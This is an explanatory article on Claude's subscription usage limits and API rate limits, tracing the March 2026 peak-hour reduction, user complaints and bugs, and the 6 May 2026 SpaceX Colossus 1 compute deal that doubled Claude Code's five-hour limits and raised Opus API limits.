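# Claude's higher usage limits of May 2026 and the Colossus 1 compute deal

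## How Claude's usage limits work

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The same day it doubled the five-hour limits in its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers, stopped lowering those limits at busy hours for some subscribers, and let software developers send more work per minute to its Opus models. Anthropic credited these increases to the SpaceX deal and its other recent agreements for computing capacity in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

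### Why a coding agent uses more than a chat

Claude reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Training produces the model, and running it to answer requests is called inference. Inference runs on specialised chips, and every token Claude reads or writes uses some of their time.

A chat makes fairly light use of those chips, because the user types a question, gets a few hundred words back and spends the next minute reading them. Claude Code is an agent. The user gives it a programming task in a terminal or code editor, and it opens and edits files, runs tests, checks the results and continues, sometimes for hours and often unattended.

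Claude Code also sends the same text many times. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program sends the full conversation with each one, as Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code's costs. Each round of tool use brings another request. If every step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents and output, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but Claude Code has sent about 2.55 million tokens in total. Caching reduces the usage from this repetition, because Anthropic's servers keep the processed conversation for a while and rereading it counts at a reduced rate. The cache normally lasts an hour for subscribers, so someone who returns from a longer break and asks a one-line question uses up allowance on reprocessing the entire history.

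Other agent behaviors also increase token use. The model may write out its reasoning before answering, and the default budget for this can reach tens of thousands of tokens per request. A scheduled task sends the whole conversation each time it runs, even if the user is away. Agent teams, which are several copies of Claude Code working in parallel, use roughly seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the copies plan before acting. Anthropic warns company administrators that one debugging session can consume more usage than a day of chat.

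According to the same guide, the average cost across companies is about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, at per-token prices. The cheapest paid subscription costs $20 a month. Companies' developers probably use Claude more than the typical subscriber, but the gap explains why a flat-price plan that includes Claude Code needs some kind of usage limit.

### From chips to limits

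Anthropic cannot add chips as soon as demand rises, because new capacity needs buildings, power and hardware ordered long in advance. Over days or weeks, its supply of chips is more or less fixed, and so is the number of tokens it can process in an hour. If customers want more than that, Anthropic can make their requests wait in a queue, raise prices until some customers drop out, or ration what each one gets.

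Anthropic uses some form of queueing, pricing and rationing to manage demand. Developers whose work is not urgent can submit it in batches to a queue, which can hold between 200,000 and 500,000 of an organization's requests depending on its standing, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Developers in a hurry can pay twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed on two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's pricing page. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use, so price does little to restrain their daily use and Anthropic has to rely mostly on rationing.

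In March 2026, Anthropic lowered five-hour limits at busy times but left weekly limits alone. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* quoted Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, who said the purpose was "to manage growing demand for Claude". Lowering limits only at busy times pushes work into quieter hours, when more chips are free, and need not reduce total weekly use much. Anthropic also linked limits to computing capacity in May, when Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the company's developer conference that the SpaceX deal was intended to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

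Anthropic limits usage for reasons besides scarcity. When it added weekly limits on 28 August 2025, its notice, *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users*, cited account sharing and the resale of access as well as people who ran Claude around the clock. Anthropic says its limits for developers are also meant to prevent misuse as well as manage capacity. More chips make higher limits possible, but the limits are not a direct measure of Anthropic's chip supply.

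### The plans

Anthropic sells three paid plans to individuals: Pro, Max and Ultra. In May 2026, the last two were called Max 5x and Max 20x. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that they were renamed on 30 October 2026, with prices and weekly allowances unchanged. Small organizations can buy Team plans, which cover 2 to 150 members and offer two kinds of seat. The table gives US prices and allowances as of November 2026, with allowances shown as multiples of Pro's.

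| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Limited | Occasional |
| Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x | Regular |
| Max (formerly Max 5x) | $100 | 5x | 5x | Frequent, for a variety of tasks |
| Ultra (formerly Max 20x) | $200 | None for verified accounts | 10x | Daily, for most tasks |
| Team, Standard seat | $25 per member | 1.25x | No multiple given | Members of a team |
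| Team, Premium seat | $125 per member | 6.25x | No multiple given | Heavy users in a team |

The descriptions of individual users follow Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, and the Team figures come from its *What is the Team plan?* page. Team seats cost $20 or $100 a month with annual billing. Ultra's weekly allowance is ten times Pro's, although the plan's former name included the number 20.

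Enterprise plans, which are for larger organizations, bill usage in two ways. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee in current contracts covers only access, and the customer pays for all use at the same token prices as developers. Some older, seat-based contracts include a usage allowance for each user, and Anthropic is moving those customers to the newer billing system as they renew. Only customers on seat-based contracts could gain from a higher five-hour limit.

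### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

According to Anthropic's help page on usage limits, the five-hour period begins when a subscriber sends a first message, and the limit resets in full five hours later. A subscriber who starts at 9:00 gets a fresh allowance at 14:00, whether they used up the first one by 10:30 or never reached the limit. The Claude Code guide calls this a "rolling" window, which is a little misleading because the allowance comes back all at once rather than gradually.

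Anthropic assigns each account a fixed day and time when its full allowance returns each week, regardless of when the subscriber signed up or started work. The weekly limit covers all models together. Max and Ultra subscribers have a second weekly limit for Fable, a line of models above Opus, set at half of the weekly allowance. Pro subscribers can use Fable only by paying extra.

Both limits count the same work, which stops when either limit is reached. A week contains 33 complete five-hour periods, but Anthropic's help pages do not give how many full periods the weekly allowance covers. The five-hour limit constrains people who work in occasional bursts. People who use up the allowance in one period after another will reach the weekly limit, and a larger five-hour allowance lets them reach it sooner.

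Claude's website, its desktop and mobile apps and Claude Code all draw on the same allowance, so long chats leave less for coding. Programs that a subscriber builds with Anthropic's agent toolkit and runs under a subscription login also use this allowance, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The one exception has been a temporary rise in weekly limits between May and August 2026, which Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* restricted to Claude Code. Each member of a Team plan has a separate allowance and cannot transfer unused usage to colleagues.

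Subscribers approaching a limit see a warning, sometimes with the percentage used. When they reach it, a message gives the next reset time in the form "5-hour limit reached - resets [time]", according to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*. Claude Code may get a small extra allowance to finish the step in progress. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* notes that this allowance counts toward the weekly limit, does not cover new messages and is not yet available to every account. Subscribers can then wait for the reset, move to a larger plan or pay for more usage with usage credits. With credits, they pay the same token prices as developers, up to a monthly maximum they set, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Changing to a cheaper model does not restore access, because the general limits apply to all models, but it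 helps someone who has used up only the Fable allowance.

A message about "unexpected capacity constraints" appears when demand across the whole service is too high, and subscribers can see it even when they have plenty of allowance left. Anthropic treats these episodes as normal load management and leaves them off its public status page, so that page is a poor guide to how often Claude runs short of computing capacity.

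### How much work an allowance buys

Anthropic does not publish subscription allowances in tokens. Its pricing page gives them as multiples of the Pro allowance, as in the table, but gives no quantity for Pro itself. The settings page shows subscribers their usage as a percentage of their allowance, without giving the size of that allowance.

The company does explain what makes the percentage climb. The choice of model matters, since Opus costs more to use than Sonnet, which Anthropic recommends for most coding, and Haiku is lighter still. So does the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Then there is the length of the conversation. The newest models accept up to a million tokens in a single conversation, a ceiling known as the context window, and a subscriber who lets a session grow toward it pays for that length with every further message. (The context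 window is a limit on one conversation. Starting a new conversation gets around it, which is not true of the five-hour or weekly limit.)

The task can affect usage as much as any setting. A vague request such as "improve this codebase" makes Claude Code read many files, while a request that names the function and the file requires only a few. In Anthropic's example, using a small script to pick out the lines with errors in a 10,000-line log file reduces the text Claude has to read from tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds. Two people on the same plan can therefore get very different amounts of work from one five-hour period, which makes individual reports that a limit has shrunk or grown hard to assess. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust the limits at its discretion, and without a published figure in tokens, outsiders have no fixed quantity to check a change against.

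### API rate limits

Software developers who build Claude into their own products use the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. They pay for each token, and their limits work on a different principle. An API rate limit caps how fast an organization may use a model, in requests per minute, input tokens per minute (the text sent) and output tokens per minute (the text the model writes). Here Anthropic does publish the numbers. They depend on a usage tier, which the company assigns automatically on the basis of an organization's history and standing. For Opus 5.5 the standard limits in November 2026 were these:

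| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $200,000 |

New organizations may begin below the Start tier, and the largest customers negotiate their own terms. An organization can request higher limits once it uses at least half of its current ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. The limits are maximums, and Anthropic does not guarantee enough capacity to reach them.

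Text that the API reads from its cache does not count toward the input limit. If 80 percent of an organization's input is cached, a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute lets it process 10 million. Agents resend their history at every step, so for them this exemption can matter more than the size of the limit.

The API enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket (the name is unrelated to tokens of text). Capacity refills continuously up to a maximum instead of resetting at fixed times. A limit of 2 million tokens per minute refills at about 33,000 per second, and a sudden burst can exceed it even if the total for that minute would stay under 2 million. The API rejects requests over the limit with error code 429 and normally includes the number of seconds to wait before retrying. A customer who reaches the monthly spending cap gets the same code without a waiting time,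 and service stops until the first of the next month unless Anthropic agrees to a higher cap.

Subscribers who reach a limit therefore wait hours or days, while developers usually wait seconds. A developer who stays under the per-minute rate can keep working all week, up to the spending cap, but pays for every token. According to Anthropic's page on the Pro plan, the subscription includes no API use. Since October 2026, Max has included $100 a month in API credits and Ultra $200, but subscribers cannot use these credits to get past a limit in Claude Code or the Claude apps.

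Claude Code works with either a subscription or API billing, and a user can switch to API billing by accident. If an API key is stored in the computer's settings, Claude Code uses it instead of the subscription, and Anthropic charges by the token rather than drawing on the plan's allowance.

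## Tightening limits and growing complaints, July 2025 to April 2026

### The weekly limits of 2025

Until August 2025, Claude subscribers had only the five-hour limit. Someone who ran Claude Code day and night could use up the allowance more than thirty times a week, because it reset every five hours. On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add a weekly limit from 28 August. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company wrote that some of Claude Code's biggest fans ran it continuously in the background, and that one user had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means dollars at API prices in a single month, the user's usage was worth at least a hundred times the fee.

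Anthropic's email to subscribers listed this round-the-clock use alongside account sharing and the resale of access. Running Claude overnight didn't break Anthropic's rules, as sharing and resale did, and several commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that Anthropic was blaming customers for using what it had sold them. Others sided with the company, including one who compared the heaviest users to diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet who "keep sneaking food in their backpack". VentureBeat found a similar split, with more anger than sympathy.

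Anthropic estimated that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers, based on their usage at the time. Nobody outside the company could check the figure. Those subscribers could still include a large share of the people who depend on the tool to code for a living, because many subscribers to a flat-price plan hardly use it. One commenter in the thread made this argument but gave no figures to support it.

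The company also told subscribers how many hours of use most of them could expect each week:

| Plan in August 2025 | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | None given |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 24–40 |

Anthropic has since replaced both models, and its pricing page now gives limits as multiples of Pro instead of in hours. The hours were rough estimates even then. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025), the hours a subscriber got depended on the size of the project and on settings such as automatic acceptance of Claude's edits, and people who ran several copies of Claude Code at once would reach the limit sooner. A week has only 168 hours, so a Max 20x subscriber could not have used even 240 hours of Sonnet without running copies in parallel.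 Opus 4, the more expensive model, had its own weekly limit in addition to the overall one.

The hours also bear little relation to the plan names. Max 20x came with six times Pro's Sonnet hours and about 1.7 times those of Max 5x, at twice the price of Max 5x. (A later lawsuit over the Max plans' labels uses these figures.)

### The March promotion and the peak-hour reduction

Anthropic's next change, in March 2026, favored subscribers. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour limit at all times except 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The offer covered Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, but not Enterprise, and applied in both the Claude apps and Claude Code. The extra usage did not count toward weekly limits, so subscribers could do more work in total. Under the terms, limits would return to "their standard levels at all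 hours" after 28 March.

Anthropic changed the busy hours before that date arrived. On 26 March Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code engineer, wrote on X that the company was adjusting five-hour limits for Free, Pro and Max subscribers between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, the same hours that the promotion had left out. Team and Enterprise plans were not on his list. (He gave the British equivalent as 1 to 7 p.m. GMT, an hour later than the promotion's terms. The terms were right for that week, and his times were right for British summer time, which began on 29 March.)

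The exact start date is less clear. Shihipar wrote in the present tense and gave no date. The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) treated the policy as effective immediately, while The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* dated the change to Wednesday (25 March). Subscribers had been complaining since earlier that week, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The reduction was therefore in force by 26 March and may have started shortly before Anthropic announced it, although the early complaints could have had other causes.

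Shihipar wrote that during the peak hours subscribers would use up their five-hour session limits "faster than before". The window still lasted five hours, but the same request took up a larger share of the allowance. Anthropic did not publish how much larger.

Weekly limits stayed the same. Shihipar said the change spread usage differently across the week, and The Register reported that Anthropic had expanded capacity at quieter times, leaving no net loss. The totals did not fall, but subscribers benefited only if they worked outside peak hours. Those hours made up 30 of the week's 168, running from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and, once the clocks changed, from 1 to 7 p.m. in London. A programmer in California had the lower limit only until 11 a.m., while one in New York who worked from nine to five had it for five hours out of eight. Subscribers who never came close to the weekly limit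 got nothing in return for the lower peak limit.

Shihipar estimated that about 7 percent of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, with Pro subscribers the most affected. He put the figure at around 2 percent for Max 20x subscribers. These estimates exclude people who already hit the five-hour limit and would now hit it sooner, so more users than he estimated probably noticed a difference. He advised users to move heavy background jobs to off-peak hours.

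The way Anthropic announced the change also irritated users. The company had publicized the temporary promotion from Claude's official account on X, as TechRadar noted, but announced the reduction only through an engineer's posts there and a post on Reddit. PiunikaWeb reported that one user had canceled after a week without an explanation, and that Shihipar conceded he "probably should not have dunked" on another in an earlier reply. OpenAI added to the irritation by resetting the limits on Codex, its rival coding tool, for all plans at about the same time. Anthropic kept the reduction for about six weeks, then ended it in Claude Code for Pro and Max accounts with its 6 May announcement.

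### Why allowances ran out so quickly

Complaints extended well beyond the morning peak. Some Max subscribers saw their usage meters jump from 52 to 91 percent within minutes, according to PiunikaWeb. On 30 March Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, acknowledged on X that people were "hitting usage limits in Claude Code way faster than expected". Her post drew more than 13,000 likes, according to gu-log's *Claude Code Usage Explosion* (2026). On 12 April cmaster11 (2026) shared a bug report on Hacker News under the title *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*. The plan cost $100 a month.

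Hallie reported at the start of April that the peak-hour reduction was one of two main causes of this. The other was the growth of sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, according to The Decoder's summary of her findings, *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*.

In reply to the Hacker News post, Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, pointed to people who returned to long sessions after the one-hour cache had expired. Reprocessing a conversation that has grown toward a million tokens takes far more compute than reprocessing a short one. Cherny said his team was looking into a default context of 400,000 tokens, with the full million as an option, and had added prompts encouraging people to clear old sessions before continuing.

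He had found another cause in how people set up the program. A "surprisingly large number of users" had loaded many skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) or were running many agents and background automations, often through plugins. These could use tokens without the user noticing.

Opus 4.6 also used up limits about twice as fast as Sonnet 4.6, so Hallie recommended that Pro subscribers start their sessions with Sonnet. She also suggested lowering the effort setting for light tasks, capping the context and starting a new session after about an hour away. This was sound advice for making an allowance last, but many subscribers felt that Anthropic was blaming them, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April. Alex Volkov summarized the message as "you're holding it wrong", and Derya Unutmaz, a physician, canceled a Max subscription and accused the company of dishonesty. They had some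 reason to be annoyed. Anthropic sold Opus and the million-token context as features, and by planning to lower the default, Cherny in effect admitted that the existing one was using more of people's allowances than they expected.

Software faults are the hardest cause to assess. One user claimed that two cache bugs could make tokens cost up to 20 times more, a figure that comes only from that user. Anthropic investigated, and Hallie then said the team had fixed a few bugs but that none had overcharged anyone. On 12 April Cherny said the team had ruled out regressions in the models, inference and the "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. When a commenter objected that the company's metrics must be wrong if so many people were reporting the same thing, he replied, "We are not trusting the metrics."

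The commenter had a point, because in late April Anthropic published a postmortem admitting that three bugs had affected Claude Code since 4 March. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests had missed the bugs, and that when users first reported problems in early March, the company said it could not reproduce them. The bugs degraded performance for several weeks, which drew a second wave of complaints, about the quality of Claude's work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had covered these complaints on 14 April. Users could not easily tell the two problems apart, since a worse answer often leads to another attempt, and every attempt uses more of the allowance.

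Gergely Orosz asked in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, whether the capacity shortage had led Anthropic to make Claude worse, since a weaker Claude Code used less computing power. That would give the company a motive, but Orosz offered no direct evidence that it had made Claude worse for that reason. The peak-hour reduction is the only one of these causes that Anthropic has said it introduced to manage demand.

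### The test of a Pro plan without Claude Code

Late in the afternoon of 21 April, Claude Code disappeared from the list of Pro features on Anthropic's pricing page. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month*, compared the page with the Internet Archive's copy from the day before, which still included Claude Code in Pro. Anthropic had not announced the change and soon restored the old version. Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*, reported that its support documents also briefly described access to Claude Code through "your Max Plan" alone. A new customer reading those pages would have expected to pay $100 a month for Claude Code instead of $20.

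Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, then described the change as "a small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" (new individual customers on paid plans) and said nothing had changed for existing Pro and Max subscribers. PCWorld's *Flat-rate AI plans are cracking* (2026) reported his explanation and treated the episode as a sign that fixed-price AI plans were in trouble.

Anthropic did test the removal, by its own account, but did not remove Claude Code from Pro in general. The explanation did not account for the changes to the public pricing page and support documents, which a test on 2 percent of new customers does not require. Orosz reported in May that a developer on the $20 plan lost Claude Code a few days after subscribing, and that for some paying customers it had turned out to be a seven-day trial. That fits Avasare's account if those customers were in the test group, though they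 had still paid for a plan that normally included the tool.

Avasare called it a test and did not link it to the chip shortage. Orosz thought it could look like another form of rationing. It could equally have been a pricing test, since a developer's Claude Code usage can cost many times the Pro fee at API prices.

### Growth of 80 times against a plan for 10

At the developer conference on 6 May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter of 2026 at an annualized rate of "80x growth per year". This was "the reason we have had difficulties with compute", he said, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* (2026). The company had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth.

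Amodei's 80-fold figure is what one quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year. He explained the arithmetic in a Bloomberg interview published in June (CEOInterviews, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Revenue had grown slightly more than threefold in the quarter, and four such quarters would multiply it by about 80 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Quiroz-Gutierrez's article correctly describes the figure as annualized, but its headline is wrong that the company grew 80-fold "in a single quarter".

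Revenue figures compiled by VentureBeat (2026) are consistent with a threefold rise. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, just over three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI has argued that the $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because Anthropic counts sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in full. If Anthropic counted the same way throughout, this dispute affects the size of the business more than its growth rate.

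Comparing 80 with 10 also overstates the shortage. Tenfold growth over a year is about 1.8-fold growth in a quarter. If Anthropic had enough chips at the start of January, added them at that pace and saw demand rise in line with revenue, demand at the end of March was roughly 1.7 times what it had prepared for. That is easily enough to force rationing at busy times, but far less than an eightfold gap.

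It is unclear whether demand for computing rose in line with revenue. Amodei mentioned "revenue and usage" together in May, but his calculation in June covered only revenue, and he gave no separate figure for tokens. Claude Code's growth is consistent with such a rise. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that Claude Code's weekly active users had doubled since 1 January and that business subscriptions had quadrupled. In April Anthropic also acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure", which it said affected reliability and performance, particularly at peak hours.

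The surge convincingly explains the peak-hour reduction at the end of that quarter, but it cannot explain the bugs or the weekly limits, which Anthropic had announced eight months earlier.

When Bloomberg's interviewer asked about server strain and people running out of tokens, Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing capacity "by any reasonable standard". If it had prepared to grow 80-fold and grown only 10-fold, he argued, it would have had an eighth of the business it had planned for. That is a fair defense of how much capacity Anthropic bought, but it does not excuse how late subscribers learned about the reduction. Amodei also did not expect such growth to last, and he thought a company with enough demand could always find more capacity, though it "might just take a month or two".

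## The three changes announced on 6 May 2026

### The announcement in San Francisco

Anthropic opened Code with Claude, its annual developer conference, in San Francisco on Wednesday 6 May 2026. In the keynote, chief product officer Ami Vora said that API volume had grown 17-fold in a year and that there would be no new model that day. *Live blog* (Willison, 2026) records that she then announced higher limits in Claude Code and the API "as of today", and a partnership with SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* also quotes her as saying that Anthropic would use "all the capacity" of the Colossus 1 data center.

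Other coverage gave the main role to Dario Amodei. Ars Technica reported that Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers. The two accounts are compatible, because Vora announced the deal and the new limits first and Amodei explained the purpose later. Anthropic's *Opening keynote* (2026) lists six speakers for the morning session, and Amodei is not one of them. Anthropic's *A conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026) shows him appearing later with Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in a conversation that Vora moderated. VentureBeat places his remarks hours after the announcement and quotes a promise to "pass that compute on to you as soon as we can", so he probably made them in that conversation.

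Amodei's explanation was narrower than the changes themselves, which also covered Team customers, some Enterprise customers and developers on the API.

All three changes took effect on 6 May. Anthropic described them in writing as "all effective today", which matches what Willison heard in the room. Several news reports got details wrong:

- The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* said the five-hour limits would double "within a month". Anthropic had used a similar phrase, "within the month", about its access to the SpaceX chips.
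- Axios wrote that Anthropic would "lift" the five-hour caps, which could be read as removing them. Anthropic doubled them.
- The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* correctly had the changes starting at once, but called the day Tuesday.

### Double the five-hour limit in Claude Code

The first change doubled Claude Code's five-hour limit for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. Axios and The Decoder wrote only "Enterprise", which wrongly includes customers billed by consumption.

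The window stayed at five hours, but the amount of work that fits in it doubled. MindStudio, a software company, gives the example of someone who used to reach the limit after two hours of heavy agent work and would now have roughly four. That person's wait for the reset would fall from three hours to about one. Anyone who used to last two and a half hours or more would, at the same pace, no longer reach the limit.

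The session allowance doubled on every eligible plan, so the ratios between plans stayed the same. A Max 5x subscriber still had five times the allowance of a Pro subscriber.

It is less clear how the change worked for people who also chat with Claude. Chats and Claude Code share one allowance, but the announcement mentions only Claude Code, and Anthropic did not explain how it would double the limit for Claude Code without changing it for chats. It could, for instance, count Claude Code work toward the five-hour limit at half the former rate. A subscriber who spent part of a session chatting would then get less than twice as much work out of it.

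### No more peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max

The second change ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic had not listed Team and Enterprise plans among those affected in March, so they had no reduction to end.

Peak-hour limits more than doubled for Pro and Max subscribers because Anthropic had previously lowered them. The exact increase depends on the size of that earlier reduction, which the company never published. If it was 30 percent, the limit for a weekday morning session would have risen from 0.7 to 2 times the old standard amount, nearly tripling.

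Free accounts were also on the March list, but the May announcement did not include them. Anthropic also did not say whether the reduction would continue for paying subscribers in Claude's chat apps.

### Higher API rate limits for Opus

The third change was for developers who pay by the token. In May 2026 the API had four numbered tiers (Anthropic has since replaced them with the Start, Build and Scale tiers), and an organization moved up by buying credit. The thresholds were $5, $40, $200 and $400 in total purchases, according to Chen (2026), in *How to Handle Anthropic 429 / 529 Errors in Production*, a guide for developers. Anthropic raised the limits on input and output tokens for Opus models in every tier. The Decoder published the old and new figures, in tokens per minute:

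| Tier | Input, before | Input, after | Multiple | Output, before | Output, after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 16.7x | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10x |
| 2 | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.4x | 90,000 | 200,000 | 2.2x |
| 3 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | 6.25x | 160,000 | 400,000 | 2.5x |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 5x | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2x |

The most widely repeated numbers apply only to the first row. In *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*, Schoon reported increases of 1,500 percent for input and 900 percent for output in Tier 1. These figures are roughly right (a 900 percent increase means ten times as much), but larger customers got smaller increases. An organization in Tier 4 could send five times as much text per minute as before and receive twice as much.

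The increase applied only to Opus. Chen's tables of 11 May show Sonnet, the cheaper family of models, with the same limits in all four tiers that Opus had before the announcement. Developers could now run the more expensive model at a much higher rate than the cheaper one.

### What the announcement left alone

Anthropic did not change the weekly limits on 6 May. Appwrite, which sells tools to developers, pointed this out in *Anthropic just doubled Claude Code's 5-hour rate limits* (2026) and noted that people who reach the weekly limit first would benefit less. Appwrite also wrote that Anthropic had been "explicit" about this, but the written announcement does not mention weekly limits. The clearest confirmation came on 13 May, when Anthropic (2026) temporarily raised the weekly limit in Claude Code as a separate measure.

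Anthropic wrote in its conference summary, *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026), that it had "doubled rate limits on Claude Code", but did not specify that these were the five-hour limits. A subscriber who read only the summary could reasonably have expected twice as much Claude Code per week.

None of the changes applied to the free plan, as Schoon noted. Prices stayed the same, and VibeCodeHQ (2026), a blog about AI coding, described the doubled limits as "a quiet upgrade inside existing tiers". The announcement included no increase for Claude's chat apps, or for Sonnet and Haiku on the API.

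### How many sessions fit in a week

The effect of a higher five-hour limit depends on how it compares with the weekly limit. Anthropic does not publish either number, but suppose the five-hour limit is 10 units and the weekly limit is 100. A subscriber can then use the full five-hour limit ten times a week. If the five-hour limit doubles to 20 units and the weekly limit stays the same, they can do so only five times.

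How much a particular person gains depends on how many sessions they start and how much they want to do in each. Someone who starts n sessions a week and wants d units in each one gets n × d units, unless a limit intervenes. The five-hour limit replaces d with S whenever d is larger, and the weekly limit caps the total at W. Here are five imaginary subscribers:

| Subscriber | Sessions per week | Units wanted per session | Weekly use before | Weekly use after |
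|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 5 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Stopped partway through each workday | 5 | 16 | 50 | 80 |
| One very heavy session each workday | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| One very heavy session every day | 7 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Two very heavy sessions each workday | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The change helped the second and third subscribers most. They kept reaching the five-hour limit but left half of their weekly allowance unused. Only the third gets the full doubling, which requires few enough sessions to stay within the weekly limit and enough work to fill each one. The fourth subscriber also reached the five-hour limit every day but gains 43 percent, because five full sessions now use up the weekly allowance and leave nothing for the other two days.

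The last subscriber can't do any more work per week than before. Two full sessions a day used to exhaust the weekly allowance at the end of Friday. With sessions twice as large, the same person can exhaust it by the middle of Wednesday and then has to wait for the weekly reset or pay for more. The larger sessions still help somewhat, since a long task that would have stopped halfway on Monday can now finish that day. But that task draws on the same 100 units, and a subscriber who does not watch the weekly meter could easily feel worse off.

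The table would change with a different ratio of W to S. Even the fifth subscriber would double their use if the weekly allowance covered 20 of the old sessions, while none of the five subscribers would gain anything if it covered only five sessions. Without the real figures, outsiders cannot work out what share of subscribers got more Claude Code per week from the doubling.

### The same calculation for peak hours

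The March reduction had not changed the weekly limit, so removing the reduction could not increase anyone's weekly allowance. It could only help people use allowance they would otherwise have left unused.

A programmer in New York who works from nine to five might fill two sessions a day, starting at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. Before the change, the first session fell entirely within peak hours. If the reduction cut that session from 10 units to 7 (again an invented figure), the programmer could use 17 units a day, or 85 over five working days, out of a weekly allowance of 100. Ending the reduction restores the missing 15 units. Doubling the five-hour limit as well adds nothing to the programmer's weekly total, because it has already reached 100.

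Other subscribers gained less from the change. Some had moved their big jobs to the evening, as Anthropic advised in March, and still used up their weekly allowance. They couldn't get any more work done than before, but they could now run those jobs in the morning. In Tokyo, the peak hours ran from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., and many subscribers there had probably never noticed them.

This change therefore most helped Pro and Max subscribers who worked during the American morning or European afternoon, ran out of usage partway through a session and still had weekly allowance left at the end of the week.

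### Running several agents on the API

All the agents that an organization runs on the API share its per-minute limits. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers the version of the service that Anthropic offers through Amazon, explains that all Opus models draw on one combined limit, while Sonnet and Haiku each have their own. Moving half of the agents from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet therefore gives the organization more capacity, but moving them to Opus 4.6 does not.

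Suppose each agent sends four requests a minute. Each request contains 5,000 tokens of new input, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. One agent then uses 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens per minute. (This leaves out the cached conversation history, which does not count toward the limit.) The number of such agents that an organization could run on Opus without a pause, using Chen's figures for requests per minute, works out as follows:

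| Tier | Agents before | Agents after | Limit reached first after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | Requests per minute |
| 2 | 22 | 50 | Output tokens |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | Output tokens |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | Output tokens |

Under the old limits, a small developer in Tier 1 who ran a second agent would have exceeded the organization's input limit, and both agents would have spent part of their time waiting to retry. Under the new limits, a dozen agents can run at once. A thirteenth would exceed the cap of 50 requests per minute, which was the same for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in this tier.

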